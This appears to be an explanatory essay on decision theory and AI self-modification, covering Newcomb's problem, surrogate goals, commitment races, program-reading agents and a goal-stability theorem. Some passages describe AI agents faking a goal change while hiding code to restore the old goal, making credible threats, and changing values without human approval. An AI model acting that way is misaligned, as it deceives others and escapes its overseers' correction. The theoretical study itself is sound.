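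Another of Parfit's cases more closely resembles two programs that can inspect each other. Two people share an island, and each can see how the other is disposed to act. One has a bomb and has become someone who always carries out his threats, so he can force the other to work for him. The victim can escape by visibly becoming someone who always ignores threats. Parfit adds that this works because the man with the bomb has not already threatened to disregard such a change. If he had, he would be the committed threatener in the table, and the victim's new disposition could kill them both.

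Parfit held that it can be rational to make yourself irrational, but that what you then do is still irrational. Defenders of CDT say much the same about making yourself disposed to take one box in Newcomb's problem. For a theorem about self-modification, it matters only whether the agent approves of the change when making it, and in both of Parfit's cases the agent does.

### Bargaining, promises and blackmail

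Parfit's man happens to have the right drug, and the robber happens to see him take it. Miller and colleagues argue that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broad, human-like abilities, might be able to change itself in this way and show others the change routinely. In their view, it will usually do this only if it expects the change to serve its old utility function better, cares how other agents treat it, and has a utility function that others can at least partly observe. An agent much more powerful than everything around it has little reason to change, because it can ignore how others treat it.

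Their example of a promise involves a player called Alice, who moves first and can be nice or mean. Suppose the AGI gains 50 paperclips if she is nice, and it promises her a reward that would reduce that gain by 10. Once she has been nice, the AGI has no further reason to give her the reward. Alice foresees this, so she is mean. If she can see that the AGI has set itself a large penalty for breaking its word, she can trust the promise and be nice, and the AGI gains 40 paperclips.

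The same penalty makes threats believable. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats this as a general drawback of letting AI agents make credible commitments, and gives the example of ransomware, where victims are more willing to pay a hacker who can credibly commit to restoring their data.

In bargaining, an agent that changes its goals so that it would hate to receive less than $80 out of $100 will probably get $80 from a flexible partner. If both agents make this change, they get nothing.

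Complete honesty can also be a disadvantage. In another of the paper's examples, an AGI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker destroys a castle it knows to be weak, leaves alone one it knows to be strong, and raids the surrounding fields if it is unsure. Suppose the castle is worth 100 and a raid costs 10. An AGI that everyone knows can lie always suffers a raid and keeps 90. An AGI that cannot lie will announce a strong castle, so the attacker can infer from silence that the castle is weak, and the AGI keeps 50 on average.

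Agents may face pressure to change even if nobody makes an offer or a threat. If everyone knows that an AGI could make itself honest, its failure to do so suggests that it plans to deceive. Miller and colleagues compare this with a spell that would force you to tell the truth on a first date or at a criminal trial. Once the spell existed, people would distrust anyone who did not cast it. An agent that leaves its utility function alone may therefore be worse off than if it had never been able to change it.

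The paper also describes a paperclip maximizer that expects to meet hostile agents, so it visibly changes its utility function to detest green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, producing the paperclips that the original agent wanted.

The peer reviews published with *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* contain two serious objections. One referee asked why the agent would not adopt the better behaviour and keep its old goal. The revised paper answers with the villain and the scanner, where changing the goal is part of the best behaviour. The referee accepted the case but doubted that it supports a general claim. Another referee observed that an agent following UDT can often get the benefits without modifying itself, and that other agents would probably rather adopt UDT than change their goals. The authors chose not to take up UDT.

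Both objections apply when the other party cares only about behaviour, as Alice does, but not against the villain. An agent that switches to UDT to deal with Alice has still changed its decision rule, so the objection helps theorems about stable goals more than theorems about stable ways of deciding.

### Surrogate goals

An agent that never gives in is badly off if a threatener carries out a threat anyway. A surrogate goal is meant to limit that damage. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's page *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post in 2017.

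Baumann's post *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of Alice, an agent who fears death threats. She adds to her utility function a strong wish that nobody create a platinum sphere 42.82 centimetres across. She hopes that a blackmailer will then threaten to make the sphere rather than to kill her. She may still pay, but if she refuses and the blackmailer carries out the threat, the result is a harmless sphere and Alice is still alive.

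Suppose that the paperclip agent comes to dislike the sphere as much as losing 80 paperclips, and that making the sphere takes as many of the threatener's resources as destroying the paperclips would. Suppose also that the agent refuses one threat in ten, perhaps because it mistakes the threat for a bluff. Without the surrogate goal, the agent expects 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 20 = 65 paperclips. With it, the agent expects 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 100 = 73. The threatener's expected gain is the same in both cases, so it has no reason to resist the change. The agent still expects fewer than the 100 paperclips it would have if no one threatened it, but the improvement does not depend on the threatener predicting anything.

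Baumann thinks it is important that threateners be indifferent to the change in the agent's goals. If the change makes threats less profitable, threateners may punish it by attacking what the agent originally cared about, to discourage other agents from doing the same. If it makes threats more profitable, it attracts threateners. Indifference is hard to achieve because the effort and resources needed to make threats vary. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* adds that the two sides usually don't fully know how attractive the different threats are. An agent that cares equally about both targets also gives the threatener no reason to choose the sphere. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, therefore has the agent care slightly more about the surrogate.

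Yudkowsky, who had independently thought of a similar idea, objected that the resulting utility function is not stable. Once the agent cares about platinum spheres, it has the same reason to protect what it cares about, and may add another surrogate goal to draw threats away from the spheres. Or it may delete the goal about spheres so that nobody can exploit it. Baumann replied that the agent could also come to value keeping its new utility function, though he was unsure how to implement this. He thought an agent following UDT would avoid the problem, because it could respond to threats about spheres as if it cared about them, without changing its utility function.

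Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to build surrogate goals into language-model agents. In their main example, Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob wants his AI agent to react the same way if she threatens to burn $100 instead. The researchers wrote 101 scenarios and compared the agent's responses to an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money in each. They also checked whether the agent overreacted to pointless threats, or tried too hard to save money from burning when nobody was threatening it.

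A plain instruction to adopt the surrogate goal did much worse than two other methods. One was fine-tuning, or further training on examples that pair threats to burn money with the model's usual responses to ordinary threats. The other used three prompts. The model first decides whether a scenario contains a threat to burn money, then rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally responds to the rewritten version without seeing the original. Both methods were about equally good at making responses to threats to burn money match responses to ordinary threats, but the three-prompt method had the fewest side effects. It also leaves the model that makes the decision unchanged, so the whole system has a new policy without any part of it having a new goal. The fine-tuning experiments all used GPT-3.5, a very old model by 2026 standards, and the scenarios only let the agent give in or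 refuse.

A rule that forbids goal changes would also rule out surrogate goals. DiGiovanni imagines developers who prohibit an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AIs killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal that might make the conflict less destructive. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when humans cannot be consulted.

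### Commitment races

A committed threatener gets 30 paperclips from any agent that chooses its response afterwards. But if the agent visibly commits to refusing before the threatener decides, the threatener gains nothing by threatening it. Each side therefore wants to commit first.

Daniel Kokotajlo described this situation in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), arguing that agents that choose only by consequences are both "bullies" and "cowards" because they make threats and give in to them whenever doing so benefits them. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. Which agent counts as first depends on what each had learned about the other when it committed, so it may not be the one that committed earlier.

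If the paperclip agent and the threatener each commit without knowing about the other, the agent loses 80 paperclips and the threatener spends resources destroying them. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they use slightly different standards for what counts as a reasonable demand. When they meet years later, their commitments force them into war. The disputed baseline could cause the same kind of conflict if one agent sees a demand as blackmail and its neighbour sees it as an ordinary price.

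DiGiovanni gives a simpler version, in which two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource before either can check what the other has done. Each could instead agree to drop its demand if it is incompatible with the other's. But each may keep its commitment unconditional in case the other exploits this flexibility by demanding more.

Adopting UDT does not remove the problem. Kokotajlo compared this to making many commitments at once, and an agent that does so early has had little time to work out which commitments are wise. He thought the problem might be very serious. He considered the objection that brutal threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people, and replied that an AI could bind itself much more firmly than a person by altering its code.

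### Agents that read each other's code

Kokotajlo's argument assumes that agents can learn about each other's commitments. Open-source game theory studies the clearest case, in which every player is a program that can read the other programs before it acts. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) applies it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Whatever the other does, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

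*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that giving up some of your own options can help in games where it reassures the other player, but in the prisoner's dilemma no one-sided promise leads to mutual cooperation. A player needs to make its cooperation depend on the other's. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that a program can do this by cooperating only with exact copies of itself, though this fails if the other program differs by even one character.

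Critch and colleagues study programs that search for proofs about each other. DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", looks for a proof of up to k characters that its opponent will cooperate, and defects if it finds none. CUPOD, "cooperate unless proof of defection", looks for a proof that its opponent will defect, and cooperates if it finds none. When k is large enough, two copies of DUPOC cooperate and two copies of CUPOD defect, even though CUPOD sounds friendlier.

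The result rests on a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Roughly, if one can prove that a short proof of some statement would make it true, one can prove the statement. Two copies of DUPOC are programmed so that a short proof of "both cooperate" would make them cooperate. By the theorem, a proof of that statement therefore exists, and the programs find it and cooperate. The same reasoning shows that there is a proof that two copies of CUPOD both defect. When Critch and colleagues asked around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two copies of DUPOC would do, about 95% guessed wrong.

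DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so nobody can exploit it. But it also defects against a program that would cooperate with it when that program's code is too tangled for a short proof of cooperation. DUPOC can therefore treat two programs with the same policy differently, and the tangled one would gain by rewriting itself more clearly, even if its goal and its behaviour towards others stayed the same. This pressure is milder than Omega's offer, but it shows that agents can have reason to care about more than each other's policies even when they have no interest in each other's goals.

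Open code does not always protect its owner from threats. A threatener that can read the paperclip agent's code can see whether it would refuse or pay. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work by Vojtěch Kovařík and colleagues in which the ability to simulate other agents can leave players worse off by making new threats possible. It also cites experiments in which language-model agents that could read each other's programs sometimes cooperated and sometimes deceived each other.

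### Would anyone believe the change?

Changing a goal to deter a threat works only if the threatener is nearly certain that the goal has changed. Suppose the threatener thinks the agent will pay with probability p. It gains 30 if the agent pays and loses 1 if it has to destroy the paperclips, so a threat is worth making when 30p > 1 − p, or when p is more than 1/31. The agent must therefore convince it that the chance of payment is no more than about 3%. Threats are harder to deter when the threatener would lose less by carrying them out. If it would lose 10 by destroying the paperclips, a chance of up to 25% would be low enough to deter it.

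*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use a decisive AI advantage against them. It distinguishes two ways to make a commitment believable. One is to send costly signals, which reveal intentions or change incentives. The other is to remove the unwanted option, which makes the commitment difficult or impossible to break. An agent that rewrites its own goal changes its incentives, but it still has the same options unless it also gives up the ability to rewrite itself again.

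Miller and colleagues suggest that AGIs could show each other their code. If they wanted to keep other details private, they could have a program read the code and report only the utility function. But an agent gains most by appearing to change its goal while keeping it, and it could hide a virus in its code that later restores the old goal. Other agents would therefore look for evidence that is hard to fake. An agent that had changed its goal would also spend resources searching its own code for such a virus, since returning to the old goal would be a disaster by the standards of the new one.

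A surrogate goal raises a different difficulty, because once Alice truly cares about platinum spheres, she would prefer that nobody knew. Baumann therefore advises announcing the change before making it. If the blackmailer thinks the change is a trick and threatens her life as before, she is no worse off than she would be without the surrogate goal. He also suggests building the surrogate goal into an AI from the start, or letting the blackmailer verify it by running a faithful simulation.

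Conditional commitments require still more, because others must be able to check what an agent would have done in situations that never arise. DiGiovanni treats this as an open problem and asks whether it would be enough to verify that an AI has a surrogate goal and full control of the negotiation. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study commitments that others can verify afterwards. They look for safe Pareto improvements, changes to how agents bargain that leave everyone better off whatever their original strategies were. In some settings, deciding whether such an improvement exists is computationally hard.

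A referee of Miller and colleagues' paper noticed a problem that better scanners would not solve. If an agent can edit its utility function at will, a predictor that reads the function today learns little about what the agent will do tomorrow. To profit from a new goal, the agent may therefore have to make that goal much harder to change than its old one.

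## Which ways of depending on the agent must be excluded, and is excluding them justified?

Omega can respond to what an agent does, to what it would do, or to what it is. A self-modification theorem has to exclude some of these responses, and how many it must exclude depends on the agent's decision theory. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether Newcomb's problem is a fair test of rationality, and researchers who prove such theorems have drawn on that dispute to justify what they exclude.

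### Actions, decisions and algorithms

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, classified problems by what one must know about an agent to work out its payoff. In an action-determined problem, one needs to know only what the agent actually does. The factory machine is an example, since its output depends on the speed selected and on luck, no matter who selects the speed. In a decision-determined problem, the payoff may also depend on which choice the agent is going to make. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined because the agent's choice affects the payoff twice, first when Omega fills the opaque box and again when the agent takes one box or both. Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, but Newcomb's problem shows that the reverse is false.

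Outside both classes, two agents that make the same choice can get different results. In Yudkowsky's example, the Alphabetical Box, a superintelligence shows a parent box A, which holds $1,000, and box B, which holds $2,000. It will kill the parent's daughter unless the parent picks box A because its label comes first in the alphabet. Picking box A to save the child will not work, because the superintelligence monitors the parent's thoughts. A human parent may be unable to stop thinking about consequences, but an AI with access to its own code could add an exception that made it choose alphabetically on that one occasion.

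Omega's offer of 900 units of matter is also outside both classes, since an agent that kept U and made staples anyway would get nothing. So is a penalty on agents written in C++. Suppose Omega destroys ten paperclips belonging to any such agent. A C++ agent then ends up with fewer paperclips than an agent in another language with the same goal, decision rule and policy, so it has a reason to translate itself. The translation would refute a theorem that agents never rewrite themselves, but not a theorem that they keep their goals, because the new program has the same goal and policy as the old one.

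Past results can make a problem look decision-determined when it isn't. Yudkowsky imagines a vaccine B that makes people ill for a month, unless they have a certain gene, in which case they are ill for only a day. By chance, nobody with the gene has ever taken it. The records show that everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week and everyone who took vaccine B was ill for a month, so the result seems to depend only on the choice, although it also depends on genes. Past results can also make a decision-determined problem look as if it isn't one. A predictor that is right 90% of the time will give different amounts to people who choose alike, but the problem is still decision-determined if the chance of each amount depends only on the choice.

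A predictor can also be accurate without responding to the agent's decision. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes a predictor that looks only at eye colour, in a population where 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. A blue-eyed agent could change the prediction only by changing its eye colour, not by becoming a one-boxer.

Yudkowsky's definition of a decision-determined problem counts only choices that the agent definitely faces at some point. It therefore leaves out the case where Omega's coin lands tails and the agent receives $100 or nothing depending on how it would have answered a request for $10 that Omega never makes. UDT can handle this case because a policy includes an answer to every request that might arise. Under a wider definition that suits UDT, the result may depend on any part of the agent's policy, including parts that it never uses.

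### What each decision theory needs

The table shows which agents would gain by changing themselves in advance.

| Problem | What the result depends on | CDT agent | UDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory machine | The speed selected | No gain | No gain |
| Newcomb's problem | The actual and predicted choice | Gains by changing its decision rule | No gain |
| Alphabetical Box | The method of choosing | Gains by changing its decision rule | Gains by changing its decision rule |
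| Omega's offer of 900 units | The utility function | Gains by changing its goal | Gains by changing its goal |
| Penalty on C++ code | The programming language | Gains by translating itself | Gains by translating itself |

A CDT agent considers the effects of its actions. In an action-determined problem, the sort of agent it is affects the outcome only through those actions, so CDT leaves nothing out. Yudkowsky concludes that no other agent can do better than a CDT agent on these problems, and that a CDT agent has no reason to want a different way of deciding. In Newcomb's problem, being a one-boxer also affects the prediction, and a CDT agent standing in front of the boxes ignores this effect.

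Yudkowsky constructs an agent called Gloria to show what would be stable there. Gloria works out what agents who make each possible choice receive, then makes the choice with the best result. If the problem is decision-determined and she fully understands it, no agent can do better, so she has no reason to rewrite herself. A CDT agent that expected Newcomb-like problems, but did not know which ones, could resolve to do whatever Gloria would do. But even Gloria would add the exception for the Alphabetical Box. A theorem about agents like her can therefore allow predictors, but must exclude anyone who rewards or penalizes agents for how they reach their decisions.

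Even a restriction to action-determined problems may be too weak for EDT. In a case that Yudkowsky calls Newcomb's Soda, experimenters give each subject one of two sodas at random. The "chocolate soda" creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the "vanilla soda" creates one for vanilla. Subjects who drank the chocolate soda receive $1,000,000, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. In earlier trials, 90% of those who ate chocolate ice cream had drunk the chocolate soda, and 90% of those who ate vanilla had drunk the vanilla soda.

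When choosing an ice cream, an EDT agent values chocolate at 0.9 × 1,000,000 = $900,000 and vanilla at 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $101,000, so it eats chocolate. But before it drinks the soda, committing to a flavour gives it no evidence about which soda it will get. Committing to vanilla is then worth 500,000 + 1,000 = $501,000, and committing to chocolate $500,000. The agent therefore gains by committing in advance to vanilla, against its own later judgement, even though nobody predicts anything and the money depends only on a random draw and the flavour eaten. Defenders of EDT often reply to such cases that an agent can feel its own inclinations, so its choice gives it no further evidence. Yudkowsky blocks this reply by stipulating that the agent can detect the desire only by seeing which flavour it picks.

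An agent could also be stable in all of these problems because it values its way of deciding above any possible payoff. Yudkowsky regards such an agent as only trivially consistent. A theorem about it would need no condition on the environment, but it would not apply to agents that care only about money or paperclips.

### A causal agent before and after the prediction

Suppose that at noon a CDT agent considers installing a rule that makes it take only the opaque box. At one o'clock Omega will scan the agent and predict, with 99% accuracy, whether it will take one box or two, and at two o'clock the agent will choose. Installing the rule before the scan causally affects the prediction, so at noon the agent calculates the same expected payoffs as an EDT agent would in front of the boxes, $990,000 for a one-boxer and $11,000 for a two-boxer. Installing the rule is therefore worth $979,000.

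At half past one, changing the agent can no longer alter what is in the opaque box, so adopting the new rule would only cost it the $1,000 in the other box. If it did not adopt the rule at noon, it will refuse to do so now and will take both boxes.

Omega does not have to be nearly as accurate as this. If it is right with probability a, the change pays when

1,000,000a > 1,000,000(1 − a) + 1,000,

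which is to say when a is more than 0.5005. Nor does the agent have to be sure of meeting Omega. With a 99% accurate predictor, a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a meeting makes the change worth $979, which may be far more than a few new lines of code would cost.

The agent will not install a rule to take one box in every case, because another predictor may have scanned it at eleven o'clock. At noon, the agent calculates that changing itself cannot affect that earlier prediction, so taking one box there would lose $1,000. The best rule it can find is to take one box if the scan came after noon and both if it came before. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe the general result in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. A CDT agent that rewrites itself at time t will want all its later choices to be those that look best from the causal standpoint of time t, so its successor does well in Newcomb-like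 problems that begin after t but badly in those that began before.

Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents, with no predictor. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. At time 1 there is a single CDT agent, which can rewrite itself. At time 2 someone copies it, at time 3 each copy can rewrite itself, and at time 4 they play. At time 1 the agent chooses to become a cooperator, because both copies will inherit the change and it will get 2 instead of 1. If it does not, neither copy will make the change at time 3, because each treats the other's choice as independent of its own, and on that assumption defecting always yields 1 more. The agent's preferences are the same throughout, but after the copying each copy believes it can influence only its own choice.

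An agent's change to itself may not affect a prediction made afterward, because the prediction can be based on the agent's original code. In a case called Retro Blackmail, a researcher obtains the original source code of a wealthy CDT agent. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million, but will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. Before the researcher decides, the agent can modify itself to refuse. An agent whose original code would lead it to do this is safe, because the researcher can work out from that code that it would refuse.

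The CDT agent declines to modify itself because it regards the researcher's reading of its old code as independent of anything it does now. If it expects the virus to arrive in any case, refusing to pay means losing $150 million instead of $100 million, so Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might pay as much as $49 million to avoid the modification. The relevant date is therefore when the predictor's information left the agent, not when the predictor used it.

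This narrows what a theorem about CDT agents must exclude. If every predictor relies on information from before the agent's first opportunity to rewrite itself, the agent has no reason to change its decision rule because of them. The theorem can hold in that world, but the stability it guarantees includes refusing a change that would have saved the agent $100 million.

### A causal agent that nobody predicts

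It seems to follow that a CDT agent that expects only action-determined problems will never modify itself. Two commenters on an online forum disagreed about this claim. The defender argued that self-modification is a useful category because such an agent would never choose to modify itself but would choose to do other things, so self-modification must differ from other actions. The critic doubted that there was any sharp line between modifying oneself and making a toaster.

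The critic's counterexample was an agent in North America that has to respond to events in China. News takes time to arrive, so the agent does better by sending a clone of itself to China. The defender did not count an exact copy as a modification, since it has the same goal and decision rule. The critic therefore supposed that the agent could evaluate its utility function only with information available in North America. A successor in China would need a function it could evaluate there, which might only approximate the original. If everything important happened in China, the agent might even sacrifice itself to create this successor.

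The defender objected that an ideal agent only needs to predict the results of its actions, not see them, so its successor could keep the original utility function. The critic replied with a scenario that rules out such a successor. The agent has only a button, which destroys it and switches on an existing machine in China with a somewhat different utility function. Suppose the machine would make 70 paperclips a day, and only 40 would be made if the agent left the button alone. An agent that maximizes the number of paperclips would press the button, even though nobody has inspected or predicted anything.

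The defender answered that one can look at the button in two ways. If the machine's behaviour is just a consequence the agent foresees, pressing the button is an ordinary action and not a self-modification. If the machine is itself an agent, pressing the button is a self-modification, but the result also depends on the second agent's choices, so the problem is not action-determined. Strictly, the defender said, an action-determined problem involves an agent that appears from nowhere, so that nothing could have predicted it, and then picks one option from a list. No real problem fits this description, and the defender compared the idea to a perfectly straight line, which is useful even though none exists.

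This answer keeps the claim true by making it very narrow. An agent that chooses once from a list has no later choices for a new goal to influence, but most theorems about self-modification concern agents that go on acting. The critic's example still works for those agents, and it shows that the proof also needs an assumption unrelated to predictors, namely that an agent that keeps U can do whatever its best available successor could do. The hidden step in the stability proof holds in this example, because the number of paperclips depends only on what happens in the factory. The proof fails because an agent on the wrong continent cannot follow π_U, just as Sia could not press the left button and keep her goal.

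The defender also suggested a more workable definition: an agent counts as modifying itself on a problem if, when offered the chance beforehand, it would let some other agent face the problem instead. By this test, a CDT agent hands Newcomb's problem to a one-boxer at noon but keeps it at half past one.

### Does Newcomb's problem reward irrationality?

In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper, two early defenders of CDT, answered the taunt that one-boxers can put to two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" They replied that if a good predictor pays people for being irrational, irrational people will get rich. Their wealth reflects how the predictor pays people and does not make their choice rational. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute a similar complaint to David Lewis, who in 1981 also accused EDT of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein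 (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with Lewis that EDT is flawed but deny that Newcomb's problem shows it, because theories that differ from EDT elsewhere also recommend taking one box.

James Joyce developed the causalist reply in 1999 through two characters, Irene, who leaves the $1,000, and Rachel, who takes it. Rachel admits she would have been better off as the sort of person who leaves it. But the predictor knew she was not that sort of person, so $1,000 was the most she could get, and she was right to take it. When she wishes she were like Irene, she wants the options Irene had, without approving of Irene's choice.

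Rachel would gladly have become like Irene before the prediction, and that is what matters most for a theorem about self-modification. Joyce and Yudkowsky disagree about whether Rachel's later choice was a mistake, but the theorem does not need to settle that.

Chappell's *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* draws the same distinction between a disposition and the acts that come from it. On this view, Rachel would really like to have Irene's disposition while the predictor is looking, and then unexpectedly take both boxes. Chappell adds an ending to Parfit's story of the man with the bomb, in which the victim, here called Joe, has visibly become someone who ignores threats. The man with the bomb has a mental glitch and threatens him anyway. Joe ignores the threat, and the bomb kills them both. Chappell holds that Joe was right to acquire the disposition but disastrously wrong to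 act on it.

Gibbard and Harper also argued from a version of the problem in which the subject sees what is in the million-dollar box before deciding whether to take the $1,000. Of a million subjects, 10,000 have found the million, and 9,900 of those left the $1,000. Both CDT and EDT recommend taking it, since the million is already certain. If being rich were proof of good judgement, we would have to admire these people for turning down free money. Gibbard and Harper found this absurd and concluded that the argument from riches must be flawed.

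Yudkowsky accepts the conclusion that others call absurd. Any agent able to rewrite itself before the prediction would become one that leaves the $1,000, because such agents find the million. He thinks the choice seems foolish only because we judge it by the decision rule we already follow. If a new rule had to agree with the old one in every case, nobody could ever have a reason to change rules. This is a good reply for self-modification, since the agent would make the change. It is less effective against Chappell, who can accept that the change is worth making and still call the later choice irrational.

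### Are predictors prejudiced?

Yudkowsky agrees that some problems are unfair. A parent who starts to alphabetize to save a child has not shown that maximizing expected utility is irrational. One could also imagine a predictor who hates the followers of some theory and leaves the opaque box empty for them whatever they choose. Everyone should then take both boxes, because the million does not depend on their choice.

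Newcomb's predictor is different because its reward depends only on what people choose, however they reach that choice. Someone who takes one box gets the million whether they reasoned carefully or picked the box because its label comes first in the alphabet. A CDT agent that took one box would get it too. Yudkowsky therefore rejects the comparison between Newcomb's problem and a superintelligence that pays people to believe that the sky is green.

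A causalist can object that this is still the wrong sort of influence. We make decisions to bring about the effects of our actions, so decision-making shouldn't be judged by how well it does when the world responds to the decision in some other way. Yudkowsky answers with a case from Parfit. A stranger stranded in the desert promises a driver a reward for a lift home. In Yudkowsky's version, the reward is $100 and the trip would cost the driver $20. The stranger cannot lie convincingly and will have no selfish reason to pay once home, so the driver expects not to be paid and leaves the stranger there. The driver has no opinion about rationality and simply wants to make $80. People constantly try to predict one another for reasons like this, so the influence is neither strange nor arbitrary.

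Yudkowsky grants that a CDT agent would pay to protect its reputation when people judge it only by its past actions. But if everyone knows there will be exactly five such encounters, the agent has no reason to pay after the fifth, and the driver knows this and will not stop. Paying after the fourth therefore gains nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier encounter. Drivers may also notice a blush or a hesitation, which reveals something about the agent that its past actions do not.

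Yudkowsky claims that even a dependence of 0.0001 on the agent's disposition makes CDT's calculations wrong. That is true, but the error often doesn't change the choice. With the usual amounts of money, a predictor that was right 50.01% of the time would give a CDT agent no reason to become a one-boxer, because the threshold is 50.05%. Yudkowsky's point applies better to choices about quantities, such as how much money to put into each of several plans, where a small error in the calculation slightly changes the amount.

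The desert case also shows how much a fairness assumption excludes. Yudkowsky admits that the case isn't purely decision-determined, because some people blush more easily than others and some are mistaken about what they will do. A stranger who sincerely but wrongly expected to pay might get the lift and keep the $100. The best self-modification could then be one that gave the agent a false belief about itself. A theorem for UDT agents would have to exclude cases where such a belief is rewarded, even though it allows the driver to predict whether the agent will pay.

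### Who decides what is fair?

Yudkowsky and Soares defend functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT. An FDT agent treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function that a predictor may also be computing, and asks which output would lead to the best results. They concede that no theory does best in every problem. For example, a mind reader might pay $1,000,000 to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and an FDT agent would get nothing.

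The problem is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's informal definition, because the outcome depends on how the agent behaves in a different dilemma. They write that, as far as they know, FDT is reflectively stable in fair problems, and that they have found no intuitively fair problem in which a rival theory does better. They also acknowledge that they have no precise definition of fairness, so their claim about stability is a conjecture about a class of problems that is not yet clearly defined.

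The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed their paper for a journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He argues that causalists have no reason to accept this definition. By their standards Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome depends partly on the contents of the opaque box, which the agent doesn't control. If "depends" means "is correlated with", then EDT will often do better than FDT. Schwarz finds one reading on which FDT agents do better in many fair problems, but he regards it as tailored to FDT.

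Schwarz also points out that which theory does better depends on how one measures success. Someone who can already see the million in a transparent box gets $1,000 more by following CDT. FDT does better only if one also counts how often its followers face a full box. He accepts that this second measure makes sense for an engineer choosing a decision rule for an agent's whole life. An agent that can rewrite itself at noon is in the engineer's position. Causalists may therefore be right about what is rational at two o'clock and still have to expect CDT agents to abandon CDT at noon.

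Schwarz's example of a bad recommendation is a blackmailer who demands $1 to keep a secret that would ruin you. He thinks it would be insane not to pay, but FDT recommends refusing if the blackmailer is reliable enough at predicting refusals. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate how reliable for a version in which exposure costs $1,000,000 and the demand is $1,000. If the blackmailer wrongly predicts payment 0.09% of the time, an agent that refuses loses $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 demanded. For a demand of $1 and the same damage, refusing is better only if the blackmailer makes this mistake less than once in a million cases. The theories still disagree below that rate, but few human blackmailers could be so accurate.

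Schwarz suggests that a designer could get the benefits of refusing in another way, by building a CDT agent that has a vengeful streak or cares about other people. Such an agent would resist blackmail or cooperate with its twin because of what it wanted. This is reasonable for a designer, but an agent that altered itself in this way would be changing its utility function, so this defence of CDT keeps the decision rule by changing the goal.

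The complaint that predictors reward irrationality does not apply well to some cases. *Cheating Death in Damascus* includes one from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Death tells you he is coming for you tomorrow. He has already predicted whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo, and he will go to the city he predicted. He is never wrong about your choices, but he cannot predict a truly random coin, which you can buy for $1. You value survival at $1,000. If you think Death is equally likely to be in either city, CDT values going to each at $500 and using the coin at $499, so you do not buy the coin, and you die. Buying it would have given you an even chance of survival.

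Before Death made his prediction, a CDT agent would have bound itself to buy the coin, because that was worth $499 and choosing in its ordinary way was worth nothing. Death only wants to be in the right city and is not rewarding anyone for being irrational. Levinstein and Soares find it hard to believe that even committed causalists would turn down the coin, but Schwarz, replying to a similar use of Ahmed's case, says that most causalists do not think CDT gets the case wrong.

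### Fair problems and likely problems

When comparing decision theories, we can justify ignoring a problem because it is unfair. If someone threatens a child unless the parent starts choosing options alphabetically, the parent's switch does not count against the old method. But a theorem about self-modification is used to predict whether an agent will stay the same, and a parent who can switch will do so however unfair the threat is. Relying on such a theorem therefore requires evidence that the excluded problems will not occur, or that their rewards and threats will be too small to make the agent change.

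Schwarz thinks that problems like Newcomb's practically never arise in a world like ours, but that situations structured like blackmail or the prisoner's dilemma arguably arise often. Soares and Fallenstein expect an artificial agent to face such situations with its own programmers, who know its inner workings well. They imagine a prisoner's dilemma in which the programmers can predict with 90% accuracy whether the agent will cooperate. If the programmers cooperate exactly when they predict cooperation, then with the payoffs given earlier, a cooperator's expected payoff is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 and a defector's is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. A CDT agent would rewrite itself to cooperate if it could do so before the programmers examined it, but not if it got the chance only afterwards.

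## What does the theorem about rewriting a utility function assume?

Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent makes only harmless changes to itself if it foresees their effects, judges the future by its present utility function, and makes observations that do not depend on its self-modifications. The paperclip agent, which accepts Omega's 900 units and changes its goal, meets the first two conditions but not the third, so it does not refute the theorem. Everitt and colleagues call the third condition "mainly a technical assumption", but the proof fails without it.

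### Actions with two parts

In the paper's model, an agent and its environment take turns. At each step t the agent outputs an action and the environment returns a percept, which is whatever the agent then observes. Every action has two parts:

a_t = (ǎ_t, u_{t+1}).

The outward part, ǎ_t, is what the agent does to the world, such as running the factory machine at its fast speed. The self-modifying part, u_{t+1}, is the utility function the agent will have at the next step. The agent leaves itself unchanged by picking the function it already has.

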